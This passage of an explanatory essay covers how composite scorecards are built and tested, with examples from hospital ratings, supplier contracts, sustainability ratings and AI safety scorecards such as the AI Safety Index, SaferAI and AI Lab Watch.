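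Under an all-or-none rule, the argument becomes about where to set the pass mark. If companies must get at least a D in every domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pass. If the minimum is a D+, Google DeepMind fails, and if it is a C-, all three fail.

The fairest rule depends on what the domains do. Risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance mostly depend on one another, because a company has to measure a danger, plan for it and give someone the power to carry out the plan. Information sharing helps outsiders check this work, but it can't control a dangerous model. An arithmetic mean lets Anthropic's B+ in information sharing offset its D+ in existential safety, which is hard to justify to anyone who takes loss of control seriously. The capped mean prevents this and still separates the lower-ranked companies, but it gives the top three the same score. Printing the lowest domain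 grade beside the average would probably serve readers better, because it shows the weakness without hiding the differences between the top companies.

### What changed between editions

The Future of Life Institute says it kept the indicators "largely stable across iterations" so that readers can follow each company's progress. The previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and covered eight of the nine companies.

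| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
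| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |

The Institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. The additions don't seem to have lowered grades in that domain overall, since four companies' grades rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Without that domain, xAI's average grade still falls, from 1.06 to 0.54, and Meta's still rises, from 0.80 to 1.12.

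The panel changed more, as two of the eight winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined, so only six graded both editions. If four people grade a domain and the Institute replaces one of them with someone a full grade stricter, the domain score drops by 0.25 even if the company's conduct stays the same. The same replacement in every domain would lower the total by 0.25, far more than the totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed.

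Something like this may have happened with the governance grades. The four indicators were the same, but xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all went from a D to an F. All three companies could have got worse, but the reviewers also disagreed about how to treat companies with little evidence. Some saw nothing to assess, while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

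Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh place while Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. xAI's failure to return the survey, its first since the Index began, probably explains only part of its fall. Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and many of the questions concern whistleblowing, which is part of governance. xAI's grades fell most in these two domains, by a full point each. Meta returned the survey after skipping it in winter, and its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+. But DeepSeek didn't return the survey either time and fell even further than xAI, and Z.ai returned it both times and still got an F for governance.

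Ranks also exaggerate the moves, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in the winter edition. Letter grades can do the same. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary.

When a change is small, the choice of rule can determine whether the overall score rises or falls. Anthropic's published score fell slightly, but the geometric mean of its letter grades rose from 2.33 to 2.45 and its lowest grade rose from a D to a D+. Its grade for safety frameworks also rose, although reviewers criticised its weaker pledge to pause.

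The trend is good evidence that Meta moved ahead of the other low scorers, since it was the only company to rise and the reviewers could point to its more detailed safety framework. The trend is too weak to show whether Anthropic or OpenAI got better or worse. The Institute could make future comparisons much stronger by publishing a second set of scores based only on the reviewers and indicators common to both editions.

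### Five ways to score the same medical care

*Combining Multiple Indicators of Clinical Quality* (Reeves, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) tested how much the combining rule matters by applying five methods to the same two sets of audits from British family doctors. The first set covered 23 conditions in 1,178 patients from 16 practices. The second covered only three chronic conditions, but in 3,285 patients from 60 practices.

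An invented practice with three patients shows how the methods differ. The first patient needs a blood pressure check, a blood test, an eye examination and a flu jab, and gets all but the eye examination. The second needs a blood pressure check and a flu jab, and gets both. The third needs only a blood pressure check and doesn't get it. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a review of 145 publications, gives the formulas for all of these methods except the 70% standard.

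| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall percentage | Share of all needed care that patients received | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| Patient average | Average of each patient's percentage (75%, 100% and 0%) | 58% |
| Indicator average | Average of the rates for each kind of care (67%, 100%, 0% and 100%) | 67% |
| 70% standard | Share of patients who received at least 70% of the care they needed | 2 of 3, or 67% |
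| All-or-none | Share of patients who received everything they needed | 1 of 3, or 33% |

The overall percentage gives more weight to patients who need a lot of care. The patient average gives every patient the same weight, so missing the third patient's only check lowers the practice's score a lot. The indicator average gives the single eye examination as much weight as the three blood pressure checks combined.

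In the first set of records, six of the 16 practices ranked in the top quarter under one method and the bottom quarter under another, although their care was the same. The methods agreed more closely on the second set, possibly because patients with the same few conditions need similar care, so it mattered less whether a method counted patients or treatments. A contract with a few similar KPIs should likewise be safer to summarise than a scorecard that covers topics as different as bug bounties and climate research.

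With 16 practices, each quarter contains only four, and small differences in score can move a practice a long way up or down the ranking. The result still shows that a ranking based on one method may not be reliable. Reeves and colleagues concluded that different methods suit different purposes.

### All-or-none rules in contracts

Buyers sometimes count a month as satisfactory only if the supplier met every KPI. This is much stricter than it sounds. If a supplier meets each of four KPIs 90% of the time, and the KPIs are independent, it meets all four

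0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%

of the time. Over a year it would have about eight satisfactory months, although its average pass rate is 90%.

| Number of KPIs | All met, if the supplier meets each 90% of the time | Rate needed on each to meet all 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |

Real KPIs are rarely independent. A staff shortage may delay repairs and leave the telephone unanswered in the same month. If the four failures always happened together, the supplier would meet all four KPIs 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time if they never overlapped. A buyer should therefore look at past months before deciding what rate to demand.

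Supporters of all-or-none scoring have a good case in medicine. *Component Measures*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, recommends it especially where patients benefit only from a full set of treatments. CMS also describes it as a more sensitive measure of improvement. If a hospital raises its success rate on each of four independent steps from 95% to 97%, the average rises by two points, but the share of patients who receive all four rises from 81% to 89%.

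The main objection to an all-or-none rule is that it discards information, a risk that CMS acknowledges. A supplier that misses one KPI out of 20 by a minute gets the same result as one that misses them all. The rule would give all sixteen companies zero on the White House commitments, because even OpenAI, the best of them, failed five indicators. OpenAI would get the same score as Apple, which failed 26.

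The rule also puts organisations with more items at a disadvantage. If two suppliers are equally reliable on each KPI, one with four KPIs will have a satisfactory month 66% of the time and one with eight only 43%. A buyer could lower a supplier's score by splitting one KPI into two, and a supplier would have good reason to resist any new measure, even a useful one.

Both problems are smaller when the buyer applies the all-or-none rule only to items that are useless without each other, and counts how often the whole set succeeds. In the hospital contract, a backup generator has to start, carry the load and keep running until the mains supply returns. A test in which it starts and then cuts out should count as a failure, regardless of the result for the monthly report.

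## Testing whether scores and rankings hold up

Building a summary score means choosing items, a denominator, baselines, weights and a combining rule, and almost every one of these choices could reasonably have been different. Sensitivity analysis recomputes the score under those other choices, which takes little extra work once the item scores are in a spreadsheet. It often settles arguments about method by showing that the disputed choice doesn't change the result.

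### How to run a sensitivity analysis

1. For each step, list the options that an informed critic could defend. Do this before looking at the results, or it will be tempting to leave out an option that embarrasses a favoured organisation.
2. Recompute every organisation's score under every combination of options. Three choices with two options each make eight combinations, and six choices with three options each make 729, which a short script can handle. Weights can take any value, so for them the usual method is to draw a few thousand sets at random.
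3. Report each organisation's lowest and highest score and its best and worst rank.
4. Find out which choices change the order, and tell readers about those.

In an invented example, a council has three suppliers, each with ten safety targets and ten service targets.

| | Safety: met | Safety: nearly met | Service: met | Service: nearly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Supplier B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
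| Supplier C | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The council could count near misses as failures or as passes. It could give safety the same weight as service or twice as much, and it could combine the two rates with an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

| Near misses | Weight on safety | Mean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Equal | Arithmetic | 75.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| Fail | Equal | Geometric | 70.7 | 70.0 | 49.0 |
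| Fail | Double | Arithmetic | 66.7 | 70.0 | 46.7 |
| Fail | Double | Geometric | 63.0 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| Pass | Equal | Arithmetic | 85.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Pass | Equal | Geometric | 83.7 | 74.8 | 63.2 |
| Pass | Double | Arithmetic | 80.0 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Pass | Double | Geometric | 78.8 | 73.2 | 58.5 |

Supplier A scores between 63 and 85 and Supplier B between 70 and 75, and each comes first or second. Supplier C scores between 46 and 65 and always comes third.

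The type of mean never changes the order, so the council needn't argue about it. Supplier A falls behind Supplier B only when near misses count as failures and safety counts double, so the council should discuss those two choices before it rewards either supplier.

C's highest score is above A's lowest, yet C never beats A, because the two scores come from different rules. Score ranges can overlap even when the order is certain, so the ranks need reporting too. A comes first in six of the eight rows, but that 75% is not the probability that A is the better supplier. It depends on which options the council listed, and adding a third weight for safety would change it.

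### English hospitals that moved half the table

England's star ratings gave each hospital a single grade for its performance, and a bad grade could have serious consequences for managers. *Developing robust composite measures of healthcare quality* (Schang, Hynninen and colleagues, 2016) reports that six chief executives of the twelve lowest-ranked hospitals, which became known as the "dirty dozen", lost their jobs.

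Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, used data on 117 English acute hospitals to test how far such rankings can be trusted. They separated the variation in the performance measures that hospitals could control from the variation they could not. They then combined the separate indicators into a composite score and ran Monte Carlo simulations on it, repeatedly drawing the uncertain figures at random and recalculating the scores. The spread of the results shows how uncertain each score is.

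Random variation beyond the hospitals' control made their scores considerably uncertain. The scores also changed with the weights and the combining rules. Subtle changes to these moved the most affected hospitals almost half the length of the table, or nearly 58 places out of 117. A published rank doesn't show whether a hospital is among them, which would matter to a manager facing dismissal.

In *Public services* (2006), Jacobs, Goddard and Smith extended their earlier work to ratings of local councils. They again found that the judgements made in building a score could change it significantly.

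### Searching every set of weights

Schang and colleagues object that in an ordinary sensitivity analysis the analyst decides how far to vary the weights. They call such an analysis a "blind search" because it doesn't look directly for the best and worst rank an organisation could get. They instead use mathematical optimisation to find those two ranks across every set of weights the analyst allows. If one organisation scores at least as high as another under all of those weights, and higher under some, it dominates the other, and none of the allowed weights can reverse their order.

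Their method can also use more than one denominator. A health authority's infection rate might be infections per day that patients spend in hospital, which ignores people who catch an infection elsewhere. Dividing by the whole local population includes many people who face almost no risk. The method reports each authority's best and worst rank across both denominators.

SaferAI's published scores on its four dimensions let us calculate such ranges for AI developers. The table shows the ranks that five of the twelve developers could get with no limits on the weights, and with each dimension weighted at least 15%.

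| Developer | Published rank | Any weights | At least 15% on each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 2 to 9 | 3 to 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 3 to 10 | 4 to 8 |
| Cohere | 12 | 9 to 12 | 11 to 12 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly secure, but the middle depends on the weights. Allowing any weights is too permissive, since hardly anyone would judge a company on governance alone, but the ranges for Meta and Google DeepMind stay wide even with the 15% minimum. Meta falls to seventh only when risk treatment gets between 35% and about 36% of the weight and governance gets nearly all the rest above the minimum. A random sample of weights could easily miss such a narrow band, but that hardly matters here because rounding in the published scores could create or remove the band.

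### Four sources of error

Changing the weights and rules leaves the item scores as they are, and those can be wrong for several reasons.

Scorers may read the same evidence differently. In the White House study, the two scorers at first disagreed on about seven of a typical company's 30 indicators. If a coin toss had settled each of the seven, the company's score would have had a standard deviation of

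√(7 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 30 ≈ 4.4 percentage points

Four people discussing the evidence should do better than a coin flip, so the real error is probably smaller. To measure that error, a second team would have to score the same documents without seeing the first team's results.

A second team would not help with missing evidence, because it would find the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, in scoring its AI Safety Index, it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Scorers can instead ask the company, send in an auditor, or publish the lowest and highest scores that the gaps allow.

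Chance affects any measure that counts events. Suppose a supplier finishes 95% of repairs on time in the long run, against a target of 90%. If it does 20 repairs a month, it will miss the target in about one month in 13 by chance alone. With 200 repairs a month, it would almost never miss. Chance matters less for an item such as "has published a safety framework", because the company either has published one or hasn't.

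The choice of items is the hardest source of error to see in the finished score. The Future of Life Institute does not assess what companies spend on cybersecurity to protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch gives 12% of its total to preparing for extreme security. Both decisions are reasonable, but a company with excellent security that it does not disclose would gain little from either scorecard.

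A simple test is to leave out one item at a time and see whether the order changes. OpenAI's 3.3-point lead over Anthropic in the White House study comes from a single indicator, since OpenAI passed 25 of 30 and Anthropic passed 24. Leaving out any one indicator that OpenAI passed and Anthropic failed would tie them at 24 out of 29, or 82.8%. The study is good evidence that both did better than most signatories, but not that OpenAI did better than Anthropic.

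### Why the usual margin of error does not apply

Anyone who has taken a statistics course may want to put a margin of error on OpenAI's 83.3%. The textbook standard error for a proportion p based on n cases is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.833 × 0.167 ÷ 30) ≈ 6.8 percentage points

Doubling this gives a margin of about 14 points either way. The formula is correct for cases drawn at random from a larger set. An auditor who picks 30 repairs at random from 3,000 and finds 25 finished on time can use it, because another random 30 would have given a somewhat different rate.

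Wang and colleagues wrote the 30 White House indicators to cover the text that the companies had signed, not as a random sample, so there is no larger set of commitments for the margin to describe. The indicators also don't look like a random sample of all those that other researchers might have written, because seven of them come from the single commitment on public reporting, and a random draw would be unlikely to include so many from one commitment.

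The formula would give the same 6.8 points even if the scorers had been careless or had overlooked half the documents. Printing that figure would make the score look tested, even though the figure doesn't account for most of what could be wrong with the score.

### Three scorecards of Meta and Google DeepMind

Another test is to compare different people's scorecards of the same companies. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on the scorecard.

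| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 (out of 4.3) | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | 2.01 | 1.32 |

Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks for SaferAI, noticed that their results disagree with those of AI Lab Watch, which they report gave Google DeepMind 20%. They explain that they judged only the commitments in each company's safety framework, while the other assessments also count things like published research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They conclude that the assessments complement rather than contradict each other.

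This explanation is plausible, but SaferAI has an interest in it, because the alternative is that somebody did the scoring badly. Researchers who study corporate sustainability ratings have a way to check.

### How to take a disagreement apart

Investors buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, but the agencies that sell them often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

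They separated three causes of disagreement between agencies. Scope differs when one agency counts something, such as lobbying, that another ignores. Measurement differs when both assess the same thing but reach different results, for instance because one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases. Weight differs when agencies count the same thing more or less heavily.

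They began by sorting all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories and averaging each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate the weights each agency was in effect using, and could reproduce the ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. Finally, for each pair of agencies, they split the difference between a firm's two ratings:

- scope is the part that comes from categories only one agency covers;
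- measurement is the part that remains in the shared categories when both agencies' scores get the same weights;
- weight is whatever is left.

An invented company shows the arithmetic. Scorecard P gives it 80 for testing, with a weight of 70%, and 50 for security, with a weight of 30%, for a total of 71. Scorecard Q gives it 40 for testing, with a weight of 60%, and 20 for research, with a weight of 40%, for a total of 32. They share only the testing category, and the average of its two weights is 65%. (Berg and colleagues estimated the shared weights by regression instead of averaging them.)

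| Cause | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | (0.30 × 50) − (0.40 × 20) | 7 |
| Measurement | 0.65 × (80 − 40) | 26 |
| Weight | (0.05 × 80) + (0.05 × 40) | 6 |
| Total | 71 − 32 | 39 |

Across the sustainability ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The shares varied a lot between pairs of rating agencies. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between two agencies that belonged to the same company and probably used similar data.

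The exact shares also depend on the method. Measurement's share rose to 60% with a different set of categories, and scope mattered as much as measurement with another way of dividing up the difference. Weight's share stayed small in both, which suggests that people who argue about a scorecard's weights are often overlooking larger sources of disagreement. Agencies disagreed even on matters of public record. Their scores on whether the chief executive also chaired the board had a correlation of only 0.59.

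Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A firm that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in the others, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index could show the same effect, because a reviewer may grade one company in several domains.

The agencies agreed more on the environment as a whole (average correlation 0.53) than on water (0.36) or energy (0.38), so combining the scores cancelled out some of their disagreements. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings still carry useful information, especially about the link with stock returns. They oppose forcing the agencies to use one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate.

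### Scope, scoring and weights in the AI scorecards

The same approach gives a rough answer for Meta and Google DeepMind. Two companies are too few for the statistical version, but AI Lab Watch's category scores show which categories account for the gap between their overall scores.

| AI Lab Watch category | Google DeepMind's lead | Weight | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | 28 | 27% | 7.6 |
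| Supporting safety research | 28 | 14% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 26 | 6% | 1.6 |
| Preventing harm from scheming models | 6 | 21% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 13 | 8% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 5 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 4 | 12% | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 16.4 |

Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in all seven categories, so no set of weights could put Meta first. It is also ahead in all six domains of the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Different weights therefore can't explain why these two scorecards reverse SaferAI's order, though they could reverse Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings.

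The remaining explanations are scope and measurement. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind 16.4 points ahead of Meta and SaferAI puts it one point behind, so they differ by 17.4 points. SaferAI has no dimension for safety research or planning, which together supply 5.5 of those points. AI Lab Watch has no category for audits and board oversight, which SaferAI includes in its governance dimension, the source of Meta's one-point lead. By this count, scope explains 6.5 of the 17.4 points, or 37%. The rest comes from subjects that both cover, such as security and misuse, which SaferAI judged by what companies wrote and AI Lab Watch largely by what they did.

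Scope's 37% share depends heavily on how one sorts the categories. SaferAI scores a promise to test for dangerous abilities, while AI Lab Watch scores the testing itself. If these count as different subjects, the 7.6 points for assessing risks also belong to scope, and its share rises to 81%. Berg and colleagues faced the same problem. If they had matched only identical indicators, scope would have explained all the disagreement, because no two agencies used the same ones.

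The AI Safety Index offers a cleaner comparison. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers did the grading. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, so the order differs from SaferAI's even though the scope is nearly the same. The gap between the two grades is small, and Google DeepMind had updated its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. If the letter grades for all six domains are converted to numbers, Google DeepMind leads Meta by a total of 5.4 grade points, only 0.3 of which come from safety frameworks.

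Stelling and colleagues' explanation therefore holds up fairly well. The two companies' frameworks score nearly the same on both scorecards that assess them, and Google DeepMind is clearly ahead on research and testing. The companies can be called tied on how much they have promised, but there is good reason to prefer Google DeepMind on conduct.

The Index uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research as part of its evidence, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks. An omission in that record could affect both scorecards.

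The date of a score can matter as much as its scope. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores based on SaferAI's criteria, with Meta at 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind at 17%. In SaferAI's later paper the figures are 23% and 22%, so Meta's lead fell from 16 points to one. Either new framework texts or a stricter reading of the old ones could have caused this. Only dated scores for each item, with reasons, can show which.

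### What a publisher should release

Outsiders can run all of these tests if the publisher releases the material for them.

| What to release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every item score, with the evidence, the reason and each scorer's first judgement | Rescore disputed items and leave out items one at a time |
| Every denominator, with the number of items left out and why | Recalculate the rate with missing or inapplicable items treated differently |
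| The weights at every level | Try other weights and find each organisation's best and worst rank |
| The combining rule, with group scores before rounding | Compare averages, minimum standards and all-or-none rules |
| The date of the evidence for each item | Tell a change in conduct from a change in the documents |
| A range of scores and ranks for each organisation | See at once which differences are too small to rely on |

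SaferAI comes close to this standard because it publishes its weights, scores and reasons. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't test them for a halo effect. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank. The Institute could release the grades under code letters, but with only seven experts, all named, readers might guess who gave which grades.

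Ranges can be awkward to publish because readers want to know who came first. Johnes (2018), who studied newspaper league tables of universities, proposes sorting institutions into groups instead of giving each an exact rank. The five lowest-scoring companies in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, and the Future of Life Institute itself pointed out the large gap between them and the top three. Reporting those five as one group would have been more accurate than ranking them from fourth to eighth.

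## Judging whether a high score shows good performance

A score can stay high under every reasonable choice of weights and rules and still be weak evidence of good performance. If hospital staff fill in the generator log without starting the generator, the supplier passes, and recalculating its score with different weights or rules won't reveal the problem. The remaining question is validity, or how well a score measures what readers think it measures.

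### Four steps from a score to performance

Anyone who treats a high score as a sign of good performance accepts four steps, and each can fail separately.

| Step | How it could fail in the hospital contract | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The record matches what happened | The log shows a test that nobody ran | Spot checks, meter readings, interviews with staff |
| The organisation did the work well | Staff ran the generator for a minute with nothing connected to it | An expert's inspection, or a test under full load |
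| The work reduced harm | The generator runs, but nobody has wired the operating theatres to it | Results from real power cuts, or a comparison with similar hospitals |
| The scored items stand for the unscored ones | The oxygen supply is failing, and the contract has no target for it | Unannounced checks of things outside the contract |

Small doubts about each step add up. A reader who gives each one an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of

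0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

If each of the four steps independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 81%. If a step fails, the score is poor evidence of good performance, but that doesn't show that the organisation performed badly. For example, a hospital's generator may be excellent even if the hospital keeps a careless log.

### Checking the records

In its fourth report on the data behind government targets, Britain's National Audit Office reviewed 237 data systems that 17 departments used to track their Public Service Agreement targets for 2005 to 2008. It found that 50% were fit for purpose and 35% were broadly appropriate but needed strengthening. Another 8% were not fit for purpose, it was too early to judge 6%, and departments had never set up the remaining 1%.

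The National Audit Office reported in its 2009 follow-up that the share of data systems fit for purpose rose from 30% for the targets set in 2002 to 50% for those set in 2004 and 56% for those set in 2007. The auditors examined the controls on each system and gave no opinion on whether the published results were accurate. A sound system makes errors less likely but doesn't guarantee a correct figure, and a weak one can still produce a correct figure by luck.

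One of the weaker systems counted adults who received help to live independently at home. Local authorities added the people they helped directly to those helped by charities they funded, so someone who got meals from the council and lifts from a charity could be counted twice. The NHS body that compiled the figures estimated that this overlap alone inflated the count by about 20%. Only 35% of authorities estimated their own double-counting, and only a quarter of those, or about 9% of all authorities, had much confidence in their estimate.

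An error like this distorts a trend less than it distorts the figure for any one year. If the overlap stays at 20% every year, the count still shows whether more people are getting help. But if authorities start to fund more charities, the overlap may grow and look like progress.

A more basic problem with contract ratings is that many are missing. American federal agencies must rate a contractor's work after a contract above a certain value ends, so that other agencies can check its record. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2009) estimated that 22,904 contracts at the agencies it examined needed a rating in fiscal 2007, and that 7,007 of them (31%) had one. The share was 47% at the Air Force and 13% at the Department of Homeland Security. The department disputed its figure, but GAO found no reason to change it.

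GAO did not report what share of the ratings on file were favourable. If it was 90%, anywhere from 28% to 97% of all 22,904 contracts could have deserved a favourable rating.

The ratings that exist may also be too high. GAO interviewed 121 contracting officials, and some said that colleagues may "water down" a rating if they expect the contractor to contest it. More than half of the contracting managers said that raters struggled to separate the contractor's failures from the government's own, such as changing requirements. These officials came from 11 buying offices and can't represent the whole government. Still, fear of a dispute and fear of upsetting a scarce supplier both push ratings up, so a good average deserves more suspicion than a bad one.

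GAO concluded that the data were too disparate to combine into a meaningful average. NASA rated contractors on four factors and the Defense Department on up to 16, and the agencies used different scales, one of which used colours. Gaps in the data also affected contract awards. The Army gave a $280 million munitions contract to a company that had already lost several contracts for failing to perform. The official responsible told GAO that this history would have counted in the decision if it had been available. The company then defaulted on the new contract too.

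### Gains and gaming in English hospitals

When a score carries penalties, the people who produce the records have a reason to change them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) studied this problem in the targets behind England's star ratings, under which chief executives of low-ranked hospitals lost their jobs.

The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were attending. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some reached only 40% in 1999, but by the end of 2003, after the target became part of the star ratings, even the worst service was close to 70%.

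Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming, meaning actions that improve the reported result without improving the service, or while making another part of it worse:

- Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes.
- Ambulances queued outside some hospitals with patients on board until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of arrival.
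- One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Altering the times made the record false. When patients queued outside, the recorded times were accurate because the clock measured only time inside the building, but the patients still waited. At the eye hospital, new patients did get faster appointments, but people the target did not cover were harmed.

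Some of the gains were probably real. A fall from 23% to 5.3% would be hard to fake entirely, and the National Audit Office found that patients became more satisfied as waits shortened. But Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the improvement was genuine, because no one had systematically audited the data. They recommended better auditing and less predictable assessment, which is harder for managers to prepare for.

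### Job training and the missing comparison

Competent work that is honestly recorded can still do little good. Measuring its effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The American job-training programme's targets did not include such an estimate, even after officials adjusted them for local conditions.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith, 2002) tests those targets using an experiment from the late 1980s, which involved 16 training centres and about 20,000 applicants. About two thirds of the applicants, chosen at random, could enrol, and the rest had to wait 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings is an estimate of what the training achieved.

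Heckman and his colleagues compared those estimates with the short-term results that the government rewarded, such as whether trainees had a job when they left or soon afterwards. The two were only weakly related, and for some measures better short-term results went with smaller long-term effects.

Two invented trainees show how this can happen.

| | Recently employed trainee | Long-term unemployed trainee |
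|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings without the course | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| Yearly earnings after the course | $14,500 | $8,000 |
| In work three months after leaving | Yes | No |
| Result on the scorecard | Pass | Fail |
| Gain from the course | $500 | $4,000 |

The centre gets credit on the scorecard for the trainee it barely helped. A centre full of such trainees could have a pass rate of 100% and almost no effect.

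They also found that cream skimming, or picking the most employable applicants, made little difference to the programme's overall efficiency. If easy cases gain at least as much from training as hard ones, on average, choosing them wastes little money, though it may still be unfair to the people turned away. The 16 centres had agreed to take part, so they may not have been typical of the more than 600 in the programme. Even so, random assignment within each centre makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of centres' pass rates.

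No one can run such an experiment on AI catastrophes, but one is possible for parts of the problem. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute looks for "human uplift trials", controlled experiments that measure how much access to a model increases people's ability to cause harm. A developer could run the same trial with its safeguards on and then off. The difference in results would show what the safeguards prevent under the trial's conditions, which can't be learned from reading a policy document.

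### Items that nobody scored

A set of targets is always a sample of what an organisation does, and people usually choose that sample for convenience. The National Audit Office reviewed the indicators for 13 of the Public Service Agreements set in 2007. It judged them a reasonable set for eight agreements. For three more, the set was reasonable but weakened by gaps in individual indicators. For the other two, the set needed to cover more.

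The transport agreement, one of the two, promised reliable and efficient transport networks but had no indicator for train punctuality, although the data existed. The department could have met every indicator even if trains ran later each year. The agreement's value-for-money indicator used planned actions instead of actual results, which also weakens an earlier step.

The agreement on climate change committed Britain to leading the global effort to prevent it. None of the six indicators measured the quality of that leadership. One tracked the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which could fall because of a recession in other countries. Another measured whether new policies to cut emissions were worth their cost, but it left out policies that would raise emissions. It also relied on forecasts made before the policies took effect.

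The AI Safety Index has similar gaps in its domain on current harms, where it relies heavily on standard tests of how models behave. One of its reviewers called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute lists self-harm, damage to education and concentration of power among the harms that such tests miss, and says readers should treat the test results as a floor. The index's new indicator for major safety incidents helps cover harms that reach the news or the courts.

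A builder can easily test a score's coverage by holding some items back. If a council publishes 15 of a supplier's targets and keeps five others for unannounced checks, it can compare the pass rates of the two sets. A supplier that passes 12 of the 15 published targets (80%) and two of the five unpublished ones (40%) has probably been concentrating on the published targets. Five is a small sample, however, so the council should repeat the check before acting on the result.

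### AI developers' documents and conduct

The two most detailed AI scorecards both state the limits of their evidence. Stelling and colleagues, who scored safety frameworks for SaferAI, judged whether each document described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could earn marks for setting a danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, and more for promising an outside audit, even if it then hired auditors who lacked expertise or independence.

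The evaluators' scores can overrate a company that ignores its own policies and underrate one that works carefully but writes little. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are looking at. Nobody has yet measured the link between the quality of a framework and the reduction of risk, which the evaluators say they assume when they suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer.

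xAI provides a case where outsiders could see the gap. As well as releasing Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had led readers to expect, the company changed its danger thresholds. An early draft of the framework set specific thresholds for what a model could do. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, which xAI published that August, no longer contained them. A draft binds nobody, so removing the thresholds broke no promise, but the timing gives readers a good reason to doubt that the thresholds would have constrained the company.

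Companies should be most likely to keep promises when a breach is easy to see, and anyone can check whether a company has published a document. xAI's missing model card is therefore a worse sign than it may appear, though one case doesn't establish how often xAI breaks its promises. A scorer could measure how often each developer keeps its promises to publish and treat that rate as a rough upper limit on how often it keeps promises outsiders can't check.

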